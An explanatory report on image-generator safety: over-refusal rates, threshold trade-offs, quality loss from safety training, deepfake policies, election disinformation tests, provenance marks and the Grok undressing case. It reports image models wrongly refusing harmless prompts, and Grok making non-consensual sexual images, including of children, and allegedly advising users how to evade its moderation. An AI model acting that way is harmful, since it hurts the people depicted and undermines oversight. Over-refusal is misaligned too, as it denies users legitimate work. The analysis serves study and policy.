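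Safer systems generally refused more of the harmless prompts (rank correlation 0.90). Part of the correlation comes from the scoring, which counts every refusal of a harmful prompt as a safe response. Better filters could still improve safety without refusing more harmless prompts. Through the developer interface, DALL·E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro and responded safely to more of the harmful ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with only a basic image checker, refused just 2.0% of the harmless prompts but responded safely to only 19.5% of the harmful ones.

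Some refusals had little to do with how harmful the prompt was. On prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless ones and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX1.1 Pro also refused a larger share of the harmless prompts. One system refused a video game scene about planning drug-smuggling routes but accepted a realistic version of the same scene.

These rates are weak evidence about everyday use because the team chose prompts that another model had refused. Whether the copyright prompts are harmless is also open to dispute. OVERT treats educational use of protected material as fair, but the automatic judges flagged harmful content in more than 20% of the pictures that Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro made from those prompts.

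*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), which tests for stereotypes, also reports that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2's rate was 44.0% for requests about race and 29.9% for those about religion. Some of these refusals may have been justified because the test includes stereotyped prompts. But the model also refused some neutral prompts on all three attempts, including one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. A filter that blocks prompts because they mention an ethnic group makes it harder to generate images of that group.

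GPT Image 2 can also refuse harmless prompts. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), a test of AI tools for designing interactive stories, it refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. This single example doesn't show how common such refusals are.

### When a nudity detector is right and the block is wrong

A nudity detector can cause harmless images to be blocked even when it labels them correctly. NudeNet labels women's and men's body parts separately. If an operator blocks exposed female breasts but allows male chests, the service will withhold pictures of breastfeeding and breast examinations. To avoid this, the operator would need a check that accounts for the picture's purpose, or a rule with exceptions, rather than a more accurate detector.

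Over-blocking also depends on which labels a filter uses. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) counted NudeNet's detections in images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from I2P prompts. Of 613 detections, 279 (46%) were bellies or armpits. Researchers can reasonably count these when they compare models, but a filter that blocked images for any of the same labels would withhold many pictures of swimmers and athletes.

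Filters for sexual content can also affect women more than men. OpenAI's 2022 training-data filters did, but that is only one old system. OVERT reports refusals by topic, so it can't show whether services withhold harmless pictures of women more often than those of men. A direct test would compare false positive rates on matched pictures of men and women, with separate sets for art, medicine and breastfeeding.

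### Setting the threshold

Most classifiers give each request or picture a score, and the service blocks anything that scores above a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless requests. The table uses invented error rates for a million requests, of which 1,000 violate policy.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Violations missed | Harmless requests blocked |
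|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 85% | 0.1% | 150 | 999 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 1% | 40 | 9,990 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 3% | 10 | 29,970 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 110 more violations but blocks about 9,000 more harmless requests, or 82 for each extra violation stopped. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 blocks 666 more for each. An operator who considers a missed violation 100 times as bad as a wrongful block should therefore choose 0.5. A ratio of 20 might be reasonable for gore in fantasy art, which favours 0.8, while a ratio in the thousands is easy to defend for sexual images of children, which favours 0.2.

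The main argument for different thresholds in different categories is that a user whose fantasy scene gets blocked can reword the prompt or use another tool, but nobody can reliably remove an abusive picture once it has spread. The victim is also usually someone other than the user and never agreed to the risk.

OpenAI applied this reasoning to its check for children in uploaded photographs. It tuned the classifier to label borderline cases as children, so the classifier recognised only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults as adults. Some young-looking adults presumably couldn't edit their own photographs as a result.

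The case for higher refusal thresholds elsewhere is that the harm done by refusing is hard to see. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, argued that developers fixate on worst cases and overlook the jokes, ideas and useful pictures that a ban prevents. A refusal can also be insulting. OpenAI's earlier model had refused to make a person in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied that being either was offensive. Jang rejected a complete ban on hate symbols because they have educational uses, and said that OpenAI was working on better ways to identify misuse. For minors, OpenAI chose the stricter option whenever it was in doubt.

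OpenAI's tests of 4o image generation show how much over-blocking increased in different categories when the chat model was allowed to refuse requests, in addition to the other checks. The table gives results before and after this change. The prompts came from outside testers, except those for illicit instructions, which OpenAI generated automatically.

| Category | Unsafe results | Wrongful refusals |
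|---|---|---|
| Erotic content | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful images | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |
| Instructions for illicit activities | 2.8% → 2.3% | 2.6% → 5.2% |

For erotic and violent content, each percentage-point reduction in unsafe results came with a rise of three to four points in wrongful refusals. For illicit instructions, the rise was about five points. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm. Three wrongful refusals seem acceptable to prevent a sexual picture of a real person but too many to prevent a bloody cartoon, yet a single category can contain both. Setting thresholds by category is therefore imprecise, and it works only if the system categorizes the picture correctly.

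They can also confuse users, who may not know which settings apply. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the GPT Image 2 API, even at the "low" moderation setting, rejected requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT. This is one person's report, and it is the opposite of the pattern Cheng and colleagues found for DALL·E 3.

Safety training changes the model's weights, so it can affect every image the model generates. If the model becomes less accurate as a result, raising the blocking threshold does not restore its accuracy.

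### Quality loss that the usual scores understate

FID and CLIPScore, the usual measures of quality, don't directly measure whether a picture contains the right number of objects in the right colours. Yousaf and colleagues show examples in which CLIPScore was higher for a picture that had the wrong number of vases or lacked a yellow beak.

They therefore used TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with Question Answering). For a prompt such as "a small blue book sitting on a large red book", the questions might be how many books there are and what colour the larger one is. A vision-language model answers them from the picture alone, and the score is the share of correct answers. The full test has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions about objects, colours, counts, materials, activities and positions.

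The team compared its own safety method, SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization), with eight others on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows most of these methods. The last column gives the average share of unsafe results on five sets of sexual prompts, four of them designed to defeat safeguards.

| Method | TIFA | TIFA, food | CLIPScore | FID (lower is better) | Unsafe results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
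| Original model | 76.3 | 84.1 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 67.6% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 80.2 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 18.1% |
| SLD | 73.9 | 82.3 | 25.5 | 21.9 | 59.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 71.1 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 1.0% |
| STEREO | 69.9 | 79.4 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 2.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 68.7 | 23.9 | 20.7 | 0.4% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 54.9 | 23.8 | 24.9 | 7.4% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 83.5 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 1.2% |

DES, which retrains the text encoder, nearly eliminated unsafe results but lowered the model's TIFA score by 4.7 points, or 6.2%. On food prompts, the score fell by 13.0 points, from 84.1 to 71.1. The loss was not apparent from FID, which improved, or from CLIPScore, which fell by only one point.

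Yousaf and colleagues call this an illusion of high utility, which is accurate for FID but somewhat overstated for CLIPScore. Apart from a tie between DES and SLD, CLIPScore ranks every method in the table in the same order as TIFA. Its weakness is that meaningful losses look trivial. TIFA shows that the model has started getting food wrong when CLIPScore has dropped only from 26.5 to 25.5. For DES, CLIPScore also stayed nearly constant across categories, even though food was the worst affected.

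The loss can be larger on detailed requests. On 100 harmless prompts averaging 66 words, with GPT-4o as the judge, the original model scored 56.1, DES 44.5 and SAGE 53.0.

### Crowded prompts as a possible cause

Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss in quality to the text encoder's vectors. Training such as DES keeps each harmless prompt's vector close to its original position. But it handles the prompts one at a time, so many small shifts can still push the vectors together or change which ones are neighbours. If "three dogs" and "two dogs" end up with nearly the same vector, the image network has less information about how many dogs to draw.

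The team measures crowding by the spread of the vectors:

S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

Here zᵢ is the vector for prompt i, scaled to length 1, z̄ is the average of all the vectors, and B is the number of prompts. For two vectors at a right angle, S is 0.5. If training narrows the angle to 60 degrees, the spread S halves to 0.25.

DES reduced the spread over all TIFA prompts to 0.80 of its original value, and to 0.68 for food. AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder to resist attacks, reduced the overall spread to about 0.72 and lost far more accuracy. Across the categories for DES, the loss in TIFA correlated at −0.86 with the remaining spread and at −0.90 with the number of each prompt's five nearest neighbours that stayed the same.

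SAGE adds two terms to DES's training loss:

L = L_DES + λₛ max(0, S₀ − S) + λₗ (1 − ρ)

S₀ is the original encoder's spread, so the first added term penalises crowding but not further spreading of the vectors. In the second term, ρ measures how well the similarities between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours match the original pattern. The weights λₛ and λₗ set the strength of each term.

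Restoring the old pattern can also restore old links to nudity. SAGE therefore adds the vector for "nudity" to the harmless prompts before it calculates ρ. This trains the encoder to keep neighbours together even when the prompts shift towards nudity. Without this step, the average share of unsafe results in a smaller test rose from 1.1% to 4.3%.

SAGE recovered most of the lost accuracy, scoring 75.4 on TIFA compared with 76.3 for the original model and 71.6 for DES. On food it scored 83.5, compared with the original model's 84.1. Unsafe results rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%.

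The evidence that crowding causes the loss is largely correlational. The correlations cover only 11 categories, and food, which has by far the largest loss, strongly influences them. Whatever makes a category hard to preserve could cause both the crowding and the errors.

SAGE supports the explanation, because reducing the crowding improved accuracy. The spread term alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5. But the neighbour term alone raised it to 76.0, slightly more than both terms together, so keeping the right neighbours may matter more than spread. Both terms also limit how far training can change the encoder, which might preserve accuracy regardless of crowding. A test would be to strengthen DES's existing penalty for moving harmless prompts until it is equally restrictive, and see whether TIFA recovers as much.

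Crowding in the text encoder can't explain every loss in the table either. MACE and RECE edit the image network and leave the encoder unchanged, yet MACE lost 13.7 points.

The remedy also worked less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where SAGE lowered TIFA from 79.1 to 75.7. AlignGuard, the preference-trained model, had a similar TIFA score of 75.9 but produced unsafe results in 36.5% of the sexual tests, compared with 12.2% for SAGE.

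Covering more kinds of harm may further reduce quality on harmless prompts. The version of SAGE extended to violence and other categories had a CLIPScore of 24.9, compared with 26.4 for the version trained only on sexual content. In the main comparison, the methods with CLIPScores closest to 24.9 (24.6 to 25.5) had TIFA scores of about 70 to 74, so the broader version may have lost some of the accuracy that SAGE was meant to protect.

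## Real people, public figures and fabricated events

Filters for gore or nudity can judge a picture mostly by what it shows, but that is often not enough for pictures of real people. The harm depends on whether the person agreed and whether viewers will believe something false, and a classifier can't determine either from the image. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be her own holiday photo with the sky brightened, or a classmate may have made it from a photo in which she wore a coat. A picture of a president in handcuffs may be satire on a magazine cover or a hoax on the eve of an election. In each example, the two images can be identical. Users can tell the provider whether the person agreed and what the picture is for, but they may lie, so providers rely on signs that are easier to check, such as whether the person is famous, looks like a child or appears in an uploaded photo.

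### What the companies allow

The written rules of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Midjourney all ban sexual images of children and non-consensual sexual images of real adults, although xAI's chatbot, Grok, has produced such images.

The companies differ more over ordinary pictures of adult public figures. In October 2025, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show 15 well-known people at a protest. According to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), Grok accepted every request, Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT allowed about half. Google's Gemini had been among the strictest in the centre's tests, but that month it began to allow realistic pictures of people including Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Swift. According to *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson,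 2025), Midjourney had blocked all requests for Biden and Trump before the 2024 election. The block covered only those two people for that election, and it also prevented users from making satire about them.

OpenAI's policy forbids political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes of real people, places or events. Google forbids misleading claims about democratic processes if the user makes them "in order to deceive", which leaves room for open satire. In 2025 OpenAI also named satire as a legitimate use, but its system card for Images 2.5 lists religious satire among the content its safeguards should protect against, so its models may still refuse some satirical requests.

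xAI's position is less clear. Grok told testers that election disinformation wasn't on its list of banned activities. A chatbot's account of its own rules is weak evidence, though. Gemini told Chomnalez and Rubinson that it had guardrails against false information on topics of public interest, yet Google's image generator had produced every false image they requested.

Private people depend mostly on the general bans for protection. A generator usually can't draw them from their names because it never learned their faces, so someone who wants to abuse them has to supply a photo. The service then can't reliably tell whether the photo shows the user, a consenting friend or a stranger.

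### OpenAI's change of policy in 2025

Kayser-Bril reports in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that in January 2024 OpenAI promised DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. OpenAI also removed elected officials' names from some prompts before they reached DALL·E 3. These measures were meant to prevent any picture of a public figure, whatever its purpose.

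OpenAI reversed the default when it launched 4o image generation in March 2025. Users could now generate images of many adult public figures, and any figure who objected could ask OpenAI to block their likeness. OpenAI argued that this would help educational, historical, satirical and political speech. For example, a history teacher could illustrate a summit that nobody photographed, a request that DALL·E 3 was designed to refuse.

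In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang added that OpenAI did not want to judge who was "important enough" to count as a public figure, which a ban on depicting public figures would require. An opt-out list lets people decide for themselves whether they can be depicted. This is a reasonable way to avoid defining fame, but it doesn't deal with consent, because it assumes that anyone who hasn't opted out has agreed.

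The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) raised that objection within weeks and noted that politicians seemed either to have chosen not to opt out or not to know they could. BGR objected that the change made deepfakes too easy. An opt-out also puts the work on the person depicted, who may have to opt out separately with every company that allows it and may not learn they need to until after a fake has spread.

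OpenAI made the opposite choice for its video app, Sora, where people had to opt in by creating a "cameo" of themselves before others could use their likeness. OpenAI told CJR that highly realistic video and audio raise particular concerns about likeness and deception. But OpenAI also warns in the system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes in still images, so the case for treating images and video differently has weakened.

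### Technical safeguards and how they fail

The simplest check is a list of blocked names, but it misses a person whom the prompt describes without naming, and it can block a harmless request about someone with the same name. The generator can also add a real person whom the prompt doesn't name, and a check on the prompt can't find that name. Chomnalez and Rubinson asked Google's Nano Banana Pro for a fake MSNBC broadcast without naming a presenter, and it drew the real anchor Nicolle Wallace. For a false claim about the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, it added the name of the chief executive, Julie Masino, to an invented social media post.

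Concept erasure can stop a generator from drawing a celebrity by name, as the tests on 100 erased celebrities showed. But it does nothing if the user uploads a photo, because the model can copy the face from the input. For most private people, the model has no link between name and face to erase.

Face matching converts each face in an uploaded photo into a list of numbers and compares it with the stored faces of people who have opted out. False matches add up because each uploaded face is compared with every stored one. In a made-up example with 10,000 stored faces and one false match per million comparisons, each uploaded face has about a 1% chance of being wrongly matched. At 100 million uploaded faces a week, the service would wrongly block about a million. Extending protection to everyone would require a database of everyone's face, which is itself a privacy risk. OpenAI's system cards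 for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't mention face matching.

Age estimation determines whether the stricter rules for minors apply. OpenAI's 2025 classifier recognised 97% of children in photorealistic images; at that rate, it would miss 30,000 in a million. No threshold can reliably separate people just under 18 from those just over it, because they look alike.

Stricter rules for uploaded photos address the greatest risk to private people. But a ban on editing photos of people would also stop someone from removing a stranger from their own wedding picture. Checking the photo and the instruction together is more precise, but it still can't establish consent, since the woman in the coat might have asked for the bikini picture herself.

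The last option is to allow the subject but not a realistic style. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that in October 2026, ChatGPT drew cartoons when testers asked for scenes of election fraud. A cartoon of someone stuffing a ballot box can make a political point but can't pass as evidence. Restricting style protects viewers from deception better than it protects the person depicted, since a sexual or degrading drawing can still humiliate its subject. It also has no obvious equivalent for documents, which can deceive without containing a photograph.

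### Fake news pictures and election images

Several groups have tested whether image generators will illustrate false claims. NewsGuard, an American company that tracks misinformation, usually takes false claims that have already circulated online, requests an image supporting each one, and counts how often the generator produces it. In 2024, NewsGuard compared Grok, Midjourney and DALL·E on 20 such prompts. In late 2025, Chomnalez and Rubinson, also at NewsGuard, tested Nano Banana Pro with 30 prompts, based on five claims in each of six areas, including health, American politics and Russian influence operations.

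OpenAI's newer generators did badly in two tests. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that one produced images repeating false claims about candidates in the American midterm elections. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false claims about European leaders. Tremolada's *ChatGPT ha creato 33 false prime pagine su 36 richieste* (2026) reports that it did so for 33 of 36 requests. One page imitated the Italian newspaper *La Repubblica*, falsely reported that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had announced the closure of American military bases in Europe, and carried the names of two of the paper's journalists.

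| Test | Generator | Requests that produced a false image |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2024 | Grok | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| NewsGuard, 2024 | Midjourney | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| NewsGuard, 2024 | DALL·E | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Chomnalez and Rubinson, December 2025 | Nano Banana Pro | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| NewsGuard, October 2026 | OpenAI's new generator | 80% |
| Tremolada, December 2026 | ChatGPT | 33 of 36 (92%) |

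OpenAI's rise from 10% to 80% and 92% fits its change of policy, but the prompts also changed, so the policy may not explain all of it. Results can depend a great deal on the prompts. Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), which ran 40 election prompts on four generators, got disinformation from Midjourney 65% of the time, compared with NewsGuard's 45% in the same year. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the worst results. If Nano Banana Pro refused even one such request in ten, it would fulfil all 30 only about 4% of the time.

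In spring 2026, the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested six generators, and all of them produced fake election material, such as a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. The center reran the prompts in October, and Ahmed and Doyle's *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (2026) reports real improvement at only one company, evidently OpenAI. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though with some garbled text. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and no longer had a visible watermark.

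ChatGPT's two modes also behaved differently at first. The slower mode declined to make a realistic Homeland Security memo, offered a version marked as fictional, and refused to remove the mark. The fast mode removed it on request. By October, the fast mode drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower mode refused outright. Ahmed also warns that a generator may leave out one incriminating detail without telling the user, who can then add it back with another company's tool. An open refusal may therefore be safer than a milder picture for deceptive images.

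NewsGuard published its 80% result within a week of the Brennan Center's praise for OpenAI. Both can be right, because the Brennan Center asked mainly for scenes and documents about election fraud, while NewsGuard asked for disparaging images of candidates. OpenAI may have built a safeguard for election fraud that doesn't cover disparaging images of candidates or newspaper front pages.

OpenAI's own September test found far lower rates. Images 2.5 showed an unsafe image for 0.35% of political prompts with Sunburst and 0.71% with Flare. These percentages fit one and two unsafe images in a test of 282 prompts, which would be too few to rank the models. Different prompts probably explain part of the gap between 0.35% and NewsGuard's 80%, and different definitions of a violation may too. OpenAI's automated evaluation counts images that break its policy, while NewsGuard counts images that support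 a claim it knows to be false. An evaluator that doesn't check the claim could pass a newspaper front page that reports something false. OpenAI could settle whether this happened by publishing some of the political images it classified as safe.

**From test results to actual harm.** These tests measure what a generator will make, not how many people see or believe it. PolitiFact concluded that AI fakes played a limited part in the 2024 American election, when many misleading clips were real footage edited without AI. AI fakes have since become more common. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything the British charity checks, though that share partly depends on what its staff choose to investigate. Full Fact also asks how many of these falsehoods cause harm.

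Some fake images link real people to scandals. Social media users spread AI-generated images of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. NewsGuard then asked three leading generators for photos of Epstein with five politicians and found that AI tools could easily make convincing ones, according to AFP's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds,' study says* (2026).

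Fakes also make it easier to dismiss real evidence, an effect called the liar's dividend. The American Prospect (2026) cites genuine videos of a man named Alex Pretti confronting immigration officers, which people dismissed as fake. One generator's refusal to make fakes does little to reduce this effect, because the doubt comes from knowing that fakes are possible.

### What provenance marks can prove

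Providers also mark their pictures so that others can find out where they came from. OpenAI uses two kinds of mark. The first, C2PA, is an industry standard for signed metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture:

1. The generator's software writes a record of which tool made the image.
2. It adds a digital fingerprint of the image and signs the record with the company's secret key.
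3. A checker uses the company's public certificate to verify the signature, then compares the fingerprint with the image.

If both match, the company signed this record for this exact image. That establishes where the image came from but not whether what it shows is true. A signed photograph from a real camera can still show a staged scene. The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without it and many websites strip metadata from uploads.

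Google DeepMind's SynthID hides a watermark in an image's pixels, so it can survive a screenshot and many ordinary edits. OpenAI used its own invisible watermark for Images 2.0 in April 2026 and had adopted SynthID by September. Heavy editing can still weaken these watermarks, and viewers need a suitable detector to find them. Visible marks need no detector, but Chomnalez and Rubinson found that Google's could be cropped out.

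A positive result can be very useful. When Texas governor Greg Abbott posted a picture of what seemed to be a female version of the Senate candidate James Talarico, Gemini identified most or all of it as the work of Google's AI, PolitiFact reports. A negative result says much less. Suppose half of all disputed pictures are AI-made and 40% of those still carry a readable mark. If a checker finds no mark, the chance that the picture is AI-made falls only from 50% to

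(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

Fact-checkers combine several methods. For a disputed photo of Senator Mitch McConnell, PolitiFact used OpenAI's and Google's tools, which look for marks from those companies' own generators, and asked two forensic teams to examine the picture. Neither team found evidence of AI generation.

Most people would probably ask a chatbot instead, but in the Brennan Center's tests, most chatbots failed to recognise AI-generated pictures, including some they had made themselves. A California law now requires companies to add provenance data to generated images and offer free detection tools. Ahmed reports that the chatbots still failed a follow-up test after the law took effect. Detection tools help little if chatbots don't use them when someone asks whether a picture is real.

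Even a perfect mark identifying an image as AI-generated comes too late to prevent the harm to the victim of a fake intimate image. It might help investigators identify the tool, or help the victim prove that the picture is fake. But classmates who pass it around may already know that, and the victim is humiliated whether or not they believe it's real. Even with a label, the picture still shows the victim's face and stays in circulation.

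## The Grok image-editing case and the laws on intimate images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok often did so and published the results, including pictures of children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. More than a dozen people sued, as did two American states in November 2026. Grok's maker, xAI, owned X when the case began. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

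### How the images spread

In 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Fortune (2026) reports that the problem grew in late December, when Grok apparently began fulfilling many requests to alter other people's photos. A user could tag Grok's account in a reply to a stranger's photo and ask it to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

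On December 31, Elon Musk, who runs Grok's developer, xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 from the previous nine days.

The best-known estimate of how many were sexualized comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and January 8, and used an AI tool to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts. The sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, 101 of which seemed to show children. Each sampled image stands for about 231 others,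 so the estimates are

12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million sexualized images

101 × 231 ≈ 23,000 that appear to show children

Sampling error could move the first figure by only about 30,000 either way. The second figure is less certain because it comes from so few images, and a reasonable range is 19,000 to 28,000. It is also more sensitive to mistakes in judging age, since ten wrongly counted images would add 2,300 to the estimate.

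The definition of "sexualized" has a larger effect on the total. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and fluids. Musk's own bikini picture would probably count. The CCDH also didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't separate edits of real photos from pictures of invented people. Its estimate of 3 million therefore covers all sexualized pictures, and the number made without someone's consent must be lower.

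For a separate estimate in *The New York Times*, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or at least 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. One of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and single pictures aren't equivalent, but even by the lower estimate, Grok's output was much larger than that of earlier sites of this kind.

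### What X restricted, and what still got through

On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell considerably. But Quartz reported that people who didn't pay could still edit images on X.

X went further on January 14, announcing that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to paying subscribers as well. PBS reports that X also said it would use people's location to block such images where they are illegal. However, the limits didn't cover Grok's separate app and website. On X itself, Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

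California's attorney general meanwhile opened an investigation and, two days after X's announcement, ordered xAI to stop allowing such images, according to Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026). A group of 35 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia also wanted xAI to delete the existing images, act against the users who had made illegal ones, and let every X user decide whether Grok may edit their content, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* from the D.C. Attorney General's Office.

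Nine Reuters reporters then tested the new limits. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and for 29 of 43 five days later, according to a summary by the security company Malwarebytes. The drop from 82% to 67% may not reflect better safeguards, since chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. In 31 of the 45 first-round cases where Grok complied, the reporters had told it that the subject was vulnerable or that the images would humiliate them. Generators from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

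Grok seldom explained its refusals. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that it described a request as inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew a different person, so Reuters couldn't always tell whether a safeguard had worked or the software had failed.

In April, after an NBC report on similar images, X's safety team said that it prohibits people from using its tools to undress others. In June, *Wired* reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations and found that dozens led to sexualized images and videos, some made without the subject's consent, according to Social Media Today. *Wired* could see only what users had shared by link, not what Grok had refused, so its findings don't give a failure rate. But the material was on Grok's own website, so the company could have searched for it.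 IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the images disappeared from the site soon after journalists asked about them.

### xAI sues its users

In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas. It alleges that he breached its terms of service by uploading ordinary photos of adults and children to Grok and trying to turn them into explicit images. The company wants damages and a permanent ban on his use of Grok. xAI says that it suspended 52,222 accounts that year and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, the American child-protection centre, that led to at least 244 arrests, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI公司罕见起诉用户，马斯克xAI控告Grok使用者制作儿童不雅内容* (2026), a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting. By November the company was suing at least two people.

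Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, contrasts this case with the suits against xAI, which blame the company instead of the user. Someone who uploads a child's photo and asks for an explicit version is clearly responsible for that request, but this doesn't settle whether the company should have built a system that would carry it out. A court could hold both responsible, just as a reckless driver's guilt doesn't excuse a carmaker that sold faulty brakes.

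### The suits by Virginia and Oregon

Baltimore was the first of these governments to act, suing xAI in March 2026 for promoting Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people, according to GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*. Virginia and Oregon followed on November 23 with the first suits by American states. The company had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*.

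Both states rely on consumer protection law. They allege that the company misled people about Grok's safety and promoted spicy mode without adequate safeguards, and they want damages, penalties and court orders. This approach may avoid a difficult argument over Section 230, the provision of American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It is less clear whether that protection covers a picture that the platform's own model made. A claim about false promises concerns what the company told its customers, regardless of who counts as the author of the pictures.

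Virginia also alleges in its suit that the attorney general's investigators found Grok's image moderation inconsistent, and that Grok advised users on how to get around it. The state alleges that restricting image generation to subscribers didn't stop the images and let the company profit from them, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026).

Oregon's complaint is more specific about the protections it says were missing, which it calls industry standard. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) lists them as adequate testing before release, filtering of prompts and outputs, outside evaluations, and monitoring of the methods people use to get past restrictions.

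Oregon also cites a rise in reports to NCMEC's hotline from xAI and X combined, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. This is weak evidence about Grok's safeguards, because the reports cover all suspected child exploitation on a large social network, and a company that searches harder also reports more. Oregon makes a more damaging allegation, if accurate, that xAI has filed more than 135,000 reports since the start of 2025 but that fewer than one in ten initially contained enough information for investigators to act on.

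The company didn't directly address the lawsuits in its reply. It said that sexual content involving minors and nonconsensual explicit images of real people have no place on X or in Grok. It blamed users who had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and said it had promptly tightened those safeguards. It also said that classifiers screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and every output afterwards.

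The company described its checks in the present tense, while the allegations concern what it had in place when it released the feature, so that last statement contradicts Oregon less directly than it seems to. The Reuters test is hard to reconcile with the claim that abuse required a determined effort, since the reporters told Grok that the subjects hadn't agreed. No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations.

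### Which safeguards were missing or failed

Outsiders can't inspect Grok's filters, but its behaviour gives some indication of where the protection broke down.

| Safeguard | Early January 2026 | After January 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Banned child exploitation and non-consensual nudity | Also banned edits into revealing clothing by Grok's account on X, but not in the app or on the website |
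| Check of photo and instruction | Often allowed users to undress strangers | Often allowed it in Reuters' tests, even after a warning that the subject didn't consent |
| Output check | Let through at least 1.8 million sexualized images | Let through leotards and swimsuits on X, and more explicit images elsewhere |
| Public posting | Grok's account posted the results | Fewer such images on X, but public links on Grok's website |

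The written rule contributed least to the problem. It already prohibited the worst images, and its main gap was images of people in bikinis, which are revealing but not nude. X closed that gap only on its own platform, although an edited photo harms the victim no less when it comes from an app.

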